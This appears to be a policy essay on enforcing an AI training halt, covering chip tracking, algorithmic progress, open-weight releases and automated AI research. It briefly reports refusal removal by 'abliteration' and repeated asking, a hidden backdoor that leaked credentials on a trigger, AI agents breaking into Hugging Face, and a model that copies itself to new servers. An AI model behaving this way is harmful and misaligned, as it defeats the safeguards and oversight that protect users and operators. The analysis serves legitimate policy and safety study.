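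For a halt, Barnett wants a stricter system in which every new chip must prove its location to function, because an owner could switch off anything less. Nvidia has not announced anything like this. The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill, would require location verification on advanced chips, but Congress had not passed it by early December. The new tool is therefore useful mainly as a precedent. It will help with the chips Nvidia sells to cooperative cloud companies from now on, but do little about those that have already disappeared.

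Another part of the announcement could make tracking harder. Nvidia is applying new American rules on remote access worldwide, and these make it much harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries. The rules are meant to slow China. Barnett would encourage remote access for most users, because renters don't need to own chips and the hardware stays in a few large data centres. Mint reports that Alibaba will increasingly train its models on chips made by its own subsidiary. The restrictions may slow Chinese developers, but they also give them a reason to acquire chips that foreigners cannot count.

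### Training across many sites

Small clusters are tolerable under a halt mainly because each is slow on its own. Chips that train one model together normally exchange results constantly over very fast connections, so developers put them in one building or on one campus. Distributed training lets groups of chips in different places work separately for longer and exchange less data. Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups still publish research on making this method efficient.

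In principle, someone with access to many clusters of 16 H100s could use these methods to train on all of them as if they were one cluster. The methods don't lower the total cost of training, and they don't help someone who has only one such cluster. Barnett calls this one of the main ways to train a dangerous model on small, unmonitored clusters, but he doesn't estimate how large such a run could be. Anyone who tried this would still have to buy, power and maintain thousands of chips, and would need people at many sites to keep it secret.

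Governments could respond by capping the total memory of an unregistered cluster, lowering the number of chips it may contain, asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or leaving the search to intelligence agencies. Barnett concedes that a competent adversary might defeat the checks on data transfers, and that a lower limit on cluster size would make chip tracking more intrusive, since more owners would have to register. How much time these measures would gain depends on how quickly training gets cheaper.

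### When a capability falls below the threshold

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and a halt prohibits runs above 10²⁴, as MIRI's draft does. If better algorithms divide the compute required by *r* each year, training it takes 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years. This falls to the 10²⁴ limit when *r*ᵗ = 100, so *t* = log 100 / log *r*.

Barnett cites estimates of *r* from 3 to 60. The table adds 6 as an intermediate value. It also shows how soon 16 H100s (the draft's limit for unregistered clusters) or a single H100 could train the same model in a year of computing. Both columns assume the chips run at full rated speed.

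| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until the model needs only 10²⁴ FLOP | Years until 16 H100s could train it in a year | Years until one H100 could train it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 | 4.8 | 7.3 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Every figure in the first column doubles if the capability takes 10²⁸ FLOP today, but there is already no margin if it takes only 10²⁴. The starting point therefore matters as much as the rate, and nobody knows either very precisely.

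Governments could lower the ceiling as training needs less compute, but they would also have to lower the limit on unregistered clusters, so that none could train a given model faster than 16 H100s can today. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three. If it fell by a factor of 60 each year, the limit would drop below one chip within the first year. Governments would then have to regulate individual owners and eventually consumer hardware, which today's proposals mostly don't cover. Barnett thinks control through compute would probably become infeasible at some point, for instance if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

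### Why the estimates differ

Barnett's range of 3× to 60× is wide enough to change the policy. It comes from three analyses, by Ho and colleagues (2024), Ho (2026) and Scher (2025), which Barnett doesn't try to reconcile.

Such estimates can differ because researchers have to decide what counts as the same capability. Models may improve at predicting text at a different rate than on coding or mathematics tests, particularly if developers train for the tests. Researchers also have to decide what counts as an algorithm. A narrow definition covers changes to a model's design and training procedure. Including better data, post-training and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) will usually produce a higher rate.

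Distillation can make existing capabilities very cheap to reproduce, but it needs a stronger model to learn from, and under a halt nobody would be building one. A fast rate that depends on distillation could therefore describe how soon small developers match today's models, but not how soon they could surpass them. If today's models are already dangerous, the fast rate is the one to plan for. If only more capable models would be dangerous, a slower rate is probably a better guide.

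Some improvements may save a large fraction of the compute in a huge training run but a much smaller fraction in a small one, so a rate measured at the frontier could overstate what someone with a few dozen chips would gain. All these rates also come from a period when thousands of well-paid people were free to work on the problem and had large amounts of compute for their experiments.

### Slowing the research

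A halt that also restricted research would remove much of that effort. If the restrictions cut a yearly gain of 3× to 1.5×, the hundredfold margin would last about 11 years instead of four. To make it last 20 years, they would have to hold the gain to about 26% a year. That would be far slower than even the lowest estimate, so a halt meant to last for decades depends heavily on its research rules.

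Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. This fits the fast estimates better than the slow ones, because at 3× a year, a hundredfold margin would last more than four years without any restrictions on research.

There are reasons to think restrictions would have a large effect. Algorithmic progress still relies heavily on skilled people, and *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that most of them would obey the law. The book suggests making it illegal to publish certain research or share it abroad without a licence. Governments could also pay researchers to work on something else, as the United States did with former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. A ban on large training runs would itself slow the work, because researchers could no longer test new methods at full scale. Inspectors could also catch some violations.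 Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a new algorithm in a medium-sized training run would be evidence of forbidden research.

Secret work by a government would be harder to find. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may also keep them out of its classified laboratories, and researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Barnett sees one advantage for inspectors: so few people can advance the frontier that a government might struggle to recruit many of the best without anyone noticing. Inspectors would lose that advantage if AI systems could do the research themselves.

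## Released open-weight models

Limits on chips and research are meant to stop people from training a dangerous model. They do much less to stop people from using one that has already been published, because running a copy takes only a handful of chips.

People who treat the release of an open-weight model as a marker argue that nobody can recall published weights and that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. They conclude that once a sufficiently dangerous model is public, a halt on training no longer contains the danger. The two premises are largely right, but the conclusion depends on what the released model can do.

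### Why nobody can recall the weights

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It could do this because its customers had access to the models but no copies of them.

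Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes the GLM series of open-weight models, can't turn off copies that others have downloaded. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), downloaded the weights of one of these models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Hugging Face could remove the file, but this would only stop new downloads from there. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how people modified the next model, GLM-5.3, once the weights were public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

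A developer that releases a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, strengthen the safeguards when someone finds a weakness, ban a user or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Governments would have little hope of finding every copy. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A stored file draws no power and gives off no heat, so the methods that locate large data centres don't help. Compressing the model or training it further also changes the file, so a search for exact copies would miss it.

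Even people who had deleted their copies couldn't prove it. An inspector can confirm that a chip is switched off, but not that no copy of a file exists elsewhere. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem, even for unreleased models. Training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves intermediate versions, so many copies exist before anyone outside the company knows about the model. Tamper-proof logs wouldn't prove deletion, because someone might still extract the weights through side channels (physical traces that a chip gives off as it works), and this would be easier for the developer than for any outsider.

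Governments could still limit the damage. They could forbid websites to host the file and companies to use it, and most would comply. If a developer had shared the weights with only a small group, Barnett thinks authorities might be able to stop them from spreading further, although verifying this would be extremely hard. These measures would reduce the number of users, which would be enough for a danger that grows with that number, but not for one that a single user could cause.

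### Running a released model

A model's weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and its successor, the H200, has 141. One terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) of weights alone needs 13 H100s (1,000 / 80 = 12.5) or eight H200s (1,000 / 141 ≈ 7.1). The chips also need working memory for the text they are processing, and more of it for long tasks or many simultaneous users.

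Compression reduces these numbers by storing each weight with fewer bits. CAISI ran an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 instead of the 16-bit original, and reproduced Z.ai's scores on two benchmarks to check that little performance was lost. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a minimum of 217 gigabytes for that model, presumably for a heavily compressed version.

| Size of the weights | H100s (80 GB) | H200s (141 GB) |
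|---|---|---|
| 1 TB, as for the top open models | 13 | 8 |
| 500 GB, the same model at half the bits per weight | 7 | 4 |
| 217 GB, the stated minimum for GLM-5.3 | 3 | 2 |

The hardware requirement for GLM-5.3, which Cornelißen calls brutal, is a serious obstacle for a hobbyist but no obstacle for a government, a company or a well-funded criminal group. At the price given earlier for 16 H100s, 13 cost about $400,000, and renting chips costs far less.

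MIRI's draft would let anyone keep 16 H100s without registration. Together, these chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a one-terabyte model with 280 gigabytes left for running it. So the limit wouldn't keep anyone from running a model that already exists. To prevent that, governments would have to track clusters of two or three chips.

Later models may need even less hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, in 2025 models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. Those models were newly trained, so a halt would slow this trend, but it might not end it. Someone could still distil a small model from a large released one, possibly in a training run too small for inspectors to notice.

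### Modifying a released model

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that someone with the weights can often reverse this training easily. CAISI mentions one technique, "abliteration", that removes a model's refusals. Often the model refuses little to begin with. When CAISI set GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved developing software exploits, it never refused. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but AISI got past these refusals by asking again a few times.

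Outsiders can also add hidden behavior to open models. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models. The altered model leaked a project's credentials when a trigger appeared. That model was small, and the same work on a one-terabyte model would cost more.

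A bigger concern is that someone could make a released model more capable. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Z.ai's reported score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. These are the company's own figures, although CAISI's score of 21.4 for the older model is close to Z.ai's. If Z.ai's figures are right, an evaluation of GLM-5.2 at release would have missed more than half of the score that the same base model could reach.

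Z.ai has expert staff and a lot of computing power, and someone with 16 chips would probably achieve much less. But MIRI's draft allows post-training up to 10²³ FLOP, and 16 H100s at full rated speed would reach that limit in about 73 days. Nobody knows how much more dangerous that much post-training could make a given model.

### What a halt could still stop

After a dangerous release, a halt could still stop several things:

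- **Larger training runs.** A more capable model would still need a very large cluster, which governments can find.
- **Successor models.** The company that released the model could not build the next one, and the owners of small clusters could improve the existing one only slowly.
- **Large-scale inference.** At 13 chips per copy, 10,000 copies would need 130,000 chips, as many as a large data centre holds.
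- **Further releases.** Few companies can train a leading open model, and governments know who they are.

It could not stop:

- **Local use.** Anyone with a small cluster could run the model in private.
- **Fine-tuning.** Users could remove the safeguards or train the model for a particular harmful task.
- **Copies held abroad.** Norland, the fictional country outside the agreement, could run about 300 copies at once on its 5,000 H100s, even allowing 16 chips for each.

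A halt would leave the danger posed by the released model, plus whatever people can add with limited hardware, but could prevent most of the further increase. How much this helps depends on the kind of danger. If a single copy could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, a halt on training would not reduce that risk, though it would still guard against more dangerous models. If the harm required thousands of copies working together, as a very large campaign of automated cyberattacks might, control over big data centres would still prevent much of it. Models that can do AI research are harder to deal with because their users could also weaken the limits on training.

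The worst case is a dangerous model that can obtain computing power and copy itself to new servers without human help. Barnett cites a RAND report on what governments might then try, including electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions and a shutdown of the global internet. He thinks even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded against such pulses. He also notes that a model could be able to spread by itself but still be far from capable of large-scale harm.

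### How far open models trail closed ones

Closed models have usually reached each level of capability before open ones. The length of their lead is roughly how much time governments have between the first dangerous closed model and an open one that can do the same things.

Researchers measure the lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as well as a given open model and counting the months between the two releases. The lag can be short even when the difference in capability is large. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60. Because the lag only measures how old the matched model is, it doesn't show how long open developers will take to match the newest one.

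In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January, based on its own general index. Other measurements range from three to seven months.

| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
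| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber capability, two models | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capability, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI reported that the cyber lag had narrowed from the six to ten months it found for models released in most of 2025. The table as a whole doesn't show open models steadily catching up. The tests differ, and Epoch's October cyber figure, for a newer model, is at the top of AISI's July range.

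Public benchmarks may make the lag look shorter than it is, since developers can train for them. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private. AISI's results have a smaller bias in the other direction. AISI didn't try to get the best possible performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

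AISI also warned that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump in cyber capability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch's October figure suggests that GLM-5.3, released in late August, hadn't matched those two models across a range of tests, because a lag of six to seven months would put it level with closed models from about February.

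### What the lag means for a halt

Suppose open models lag closed ones by L months. If a company releases the first dangerous closed model today, a halt that takes effect within L months can still prevent an open equivalent. Governments must recognise the danger, agree on a halt and put it into force within that time. MIRI's draft allows 120 days just to find and register the world's chip clusters, which would use up a four-month lag and leave about three months of a seven-month lag for recognising the danger and negotiating a treaty.

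A ban on releasing weights could come first. It would cover only a few developers and wouldn't require anyone to count chips. But the leading developers include the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot, so the United States couldn't impose the ban alone. So far, the companies have decided for themselves whether to release weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, according to Cornelißen. It published them two weeks later, after an evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly doesn't yet cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

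The real deadline could be earlier or later than L. A company has a model before it releases it, so a government that learns of the danger from internal tests gains some weeks or months. But if someone steals the closed model's weights and publishes them, the lag is zero. An average can also hide differences between capabilities, and an open model might match a closed one on a dangerous capability early while still behind on everything else.

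### The case for releasing weights

AISI calls the risk of misuse from releasing dangerous models persistent and irreversible, but it also acknowledges that open models have benefits. A hospital or a bank can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, and nobody can change or withdraw the model later. Some safety research, including work by one of AISI's teams, also requires access to the weights.

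Competition lowers prices as well. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think-tank, argues that any cloud company can offer an open model, which pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. The fintech company Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving AI companies legal protection to cooperate on security if they release capable open models on a regular schedule, each of which would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. It admits that there may be only a narrow range of models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. Its plan is compatible with a halt on training, though a halt would soon leave companies with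 nothing new to release.

Supporters also argue that openness helps defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the guardrails on American frontier models kept them from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web also quotes, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation told Cybernews that everyone can see, and therefore fix, the flaws in an open model. But a fix protects only the people who install it, and an attacker can keep using the old version.

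Another reply to worries about release is that the danger from each model fades quickly, because software companies patch the flaws it can find and defenders soon have better models. Mcmurchie (2026), in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, answers that nobody can add new safeguards to old copies, and that some capabilities, especially biological ones, will be as deadly in 2035 as they are now.

Both are right about different dangers. A model that can find flaws in 2026 software will be less useful against 2030 software, but instructions for making a pathogen will still work. Even for software, patches take time to arrive. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at roughly $1,000 per release.

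A halt would also keep released models close to the frontier indefinitely, because no better models would be coming. But defenders would have years to prepare for a threat that had almost stopped growing, and they could use the best closed models to do it. This would help most against cyberattacks and least against dangers that have no good defence.

### Has any released model been dangerous enough?

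Barnett, who favours strict limits on AI, writes that existing systems are not catastrophically dangerous. This is not a judgement that suits his case.

Government tests so far are consistent with it but don't settle the question. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest American models. The Decoder reports that the next leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did better when AISI and CAISI tested it together but still trailed the American frontier by a wide margin. Its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with cyberattacks. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there may not carry over to a well-protected company.

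The evidence on biology is more limited. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested, but it measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail. It did not assess whether the answers were correct. CAISI also left the model's own safeguards in place, and says its results are therefore a lower bound on what someone could get from the model.

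GLM-5.3 comes closest to a warning sign. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in August 2026 that open models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He was talking about a competitor's product, but Epoch's Firefox results give the warning some support. Cheap attacks on a popular browser could do a great deal of harm, though well short of a catastrophe. Governments could deal with them by getting patches to users faster.

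Governments could therefore pass this marker soon, but there is no good evidence that they already have. If open models remain four to seven months behind, then between October 2026 and January 2027 they will match the models that the Commerce Department restricted in June 2026. That wouldn't make the open models catastrophically dangerous, but export licensing couldn't keep them from foreign users.

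## Automated AI research

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. Most plans for a halt assume that humans do this work. A model that could do it would undermine those plans even if it posed no other danger. Barnett thinks companies have an especially strong incentive to build such a model, because its danger is less obvious than that of a model that could cause harm directly.

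### Three ways it could defeat a halt

The research limits in MIRI's draft rely on few people being able to advance the frontier. The limits don't work on software that can do the same research, because anyone with the weights and enough chips can copy it.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many copies of an AI system a company could run. Its 22 authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They start with the roughly 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's computing power can generate in a day. On one benchmark, models produced about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and the authors allow for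 a factor of ten either way. They assume that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models, and they leave out the chips these researchers would need for experiments.

The same arithmetic works for a small cluster. If OpenAI needs a million H100s to produce those tokens (a round number for illustration), each chip produces about 116 tokens per second. At that rate, 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's draft allows without registration, would do the work of about 320 researchers, or between 32 and 3,200 with the same margin of error.

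A halt could also fail because of inference on existing models, which MIRI's draft permits. If one of those models could do AI research, its users could look for more compute-efficient training methods without starting a prohibited run. Each method would bring the amount needed to train a dangerous model closer to the compute ceiling. Barnett writes that to prevent this, governments would have to detect prohibited uses such as AI research, or verify that chips run only approved models. Detection would be difficult because a request to speed up a training script looks much like any other programming task.

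Chan and colleagues expect progress in an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare their measures in advance. In their central calculation, AI eventually advances ten times as fast as it does today, so a year of progress at today's rate takes about five weeks. At that pace, AI would make more than three years of such progress in the 120 days that MIRI's draft allows for registering chips.

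These problems arise at different levels of automation. Copies of an AI researcher make limits on research ineffective only if they can replace the scarce human researchers, but progress could become too fast for governments to keep up with even while humans still direct all of the work.

### Grades of automation

It helps to separate four grades.

| Grade | What AI systems do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
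| Assistance | Write code and run experiments on request | Choose the problems, direct the work and check the results |
| Supervised automation | Complete whole pieces of research | Set goals and supervise at a high level |
| Full automation | Design, build and test the next model | Nothing that the work depends on |
| Self-sustaining loop | Speed up their own improvement, again and again | Add no further labour or chips |

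Authors use the same terms for different degrees of automation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, in which a system designs and develops its own successor. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term because people use it inconsistently. They call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, whether or not AI has replaced them. They mainly ask whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI systems can keep speeding up progress without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs.

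"Intelligence explosion" is just as ambiguous. Cunningham and colleagues define it as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, which is mathematically possible but physically impossible. Chan and colleagues define it as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

Barnett's threshold is the vaguest. His definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any that can "substantially aid" in developing a harmful one. He judges that no existing model qualifies, even though AI models already help build their successors, so his threshold must be above today's level of help. He doesn't say how far above.

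The grades could arrive out of order. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than humans at designing machines would unquestionably set off an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that progress could instead taper off after full automation if each improvement were much harder to find than the last. A loop could also become self-sustaining while people still took part, if better models raised those people's output enough.

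*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) also distinguishes between agents that improve a product, such as the efficiency of a training run, and agents that make their own research process more efficient. Most current research agents are of the first kind. Some newer systems improve their own process, but it is unclear how well this works for frontier research.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

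Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic published several measurements in June 2026.

| Measurement | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Doesn't show how much the code matters |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Measures quantity rather than quality |
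| Staff estimates of their own output | Median of about 4 times what they would produce without AI (130 people, March 2026) | Self-reported, and probably too high |
| Speeding up a small training program | About 52-fold in April 2026, up from 3-fold in May 2025; a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold | Depends on how inefficient the original program was |
| Choosing the next step in a research session | Better than the human's choice in 64% of 129 cases | Anthropic picked cases in which the human had gone astray |

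Anthropic itself mentions most of these weaknesses. In the test of research judgement, another Claude model judged which next step was better, and it had access to the session's outcome. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 cases in which the human had chosen well, the judge rated the model's suggestion better in only about 20% of them.

Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

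These results are at the level of assistance, or early supervised automation. Anthropic's later index is meant to measure supervised automation directly. Chan and colleagues report that, on this index, the share of the company's research and development that Claude completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models rated the work, so any bias towards their own contributions would affect the result. The index also doesn't show whether the 26% includes the work that matters most for the next model.

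OpenAI tracks similar measures, including contributor productivity, experiment speed, and how often people have to intervene in tasks of different lengths, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less to grow that much, so the figure mostly shows how recently OpenAI began using agents heavily. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher able to advance deep learning by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

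### How much faster is the research?

Making individual researchers more productive doesn't speed up progress by the same amount, because they also wait for experiments, reviews and training runs. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as Claude produced more code.

Thomas Kwa of METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate what eight times as much code implies for researchers' output. Kwa (2026) finds that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming that each line is as good as before and that standard economic models apply. He says that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no other human did.

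Anthropic had estimated that AI progress would double only if the gain in staff productivity were roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this very hard to believe and guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. Staff surveys can't settle the matter. METR (2026) reviewed the AI research part of Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation.

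The best evidence so far appeared on 5 November 2026, after Anthropic had given METR access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. On Anthropic's capability index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

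METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but calls that figure very uncertain. AI contributed mostly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

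If the doubling is real, Redwood's guess looks better than Anthropic's estimate, which put the uplift from AI at only a tenth of what would be needed to double progress. Anthropic's estimate could still be right if something other than AI caused most of the acceleration.

The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. On the other hand, Infobae reports that further automation could make METR's figure too low. Much also depends on models that outsiders can't test. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once in 2026 and otherwise kept its old pace.

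Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's report, and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said this material was commercially sensitive and could have shown competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it model access and tokens, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The report still improves significantly on a staff survey, because people outside the company saw the data and drew their own conclusions.

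A doubling of speed would matter for a halt even if humans remained in charge of everything. If it also applied to algorithmic efficiency, the compute needed for a given capability would fall ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the hundredfold margin considered earlier would last about two years instead of four. METR didn't measure algorithmic efficiency, and its estimate for capabilities may not apply to it.

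### Can the loop sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's feedback is strong enough to keep accelerating progress on its own. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort;
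- the proportional increase in research effort from one more unit of model capability;
- the number of units of capability gained for a given proportional increase in algorithmic efficiency.

They measure capability in points on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they set the return to research at 1. Epoch's data suggest that the last number is about 6.5, if better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in compute. One more point of capability would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15% (1/6.5).

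To estimate the actual effect, they compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive over those 16 points, productivity would have risen by ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. Because this is below 15%, they conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

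This conclusion depends on the inputs. The paper lists other estimates of algorithmic progress, and using the highest one reverses the conclusion if research effort still triples each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Effect per point needed for a self-sustaining loop | Met if staff are 4 times as productive (9% per point)? | Met if they are twice as productive (4% per point)? |
|---|---|---|---|
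| 3× | 15% | No | No |
| 3.5× | 13% | No | No |
| 10× | 7% | Yes | No |

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very probably too high. They add that human work is only one input to research, so total research effort should rise by less than staff productivity. Both points support their conclusion. But they describe their calibration as very rough, and OpenAI's rapid increase in the use of coding agents suggests that the old growth rates no longer hold.

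Chan and colleagues consider a later stage, after full automation. They use *r* to compare the growth in research effort with the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below. Estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, although two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1.

With average values from those estimates, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months, and progress would then be more than ten times as fast as today. The calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data. It also uses estimates of *r* from years when compute was growing quickly, which may overstate how productive software research would be with a fixed stock of chips.

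The two groups' views are compatible, since Chan and colleagues also think that productivity gains have not reached the level needed for an explosion but are probably approaching it. Both groups also list obstacles that nobody has measured well. A frontier training run can take three months or more, however fast the research is. Internet data may run short after 2028. AI may speed up only research that has quick, clear tests. Some of the gains could also come in a short spurt because they have a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient.

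*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. They were divided on explosive growth, with academics more sceptical than researchers at frontier companies, who know more about the latest systems but work for firms whose value depends on those systems. The interviews took place before most of the acceleration that METR later reported.

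A halt could fail even without a self-sustaining loop. If automated research kept improving algorithms at the old rate after human researchers stopped, the margin below the compute ceiling would run out as soon as it would have if they had continued. A self-sustaining loop matters mainly because it would leave governments so little time to respond.

### Switching off the chips

The obvious objection is that automated researchers still need chips, which governments can switch off. They need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and nearly all of the rest went to experiments. A halt that closed the large clusters would leave millions of automated researchers with almost nowhere to test their ideas.

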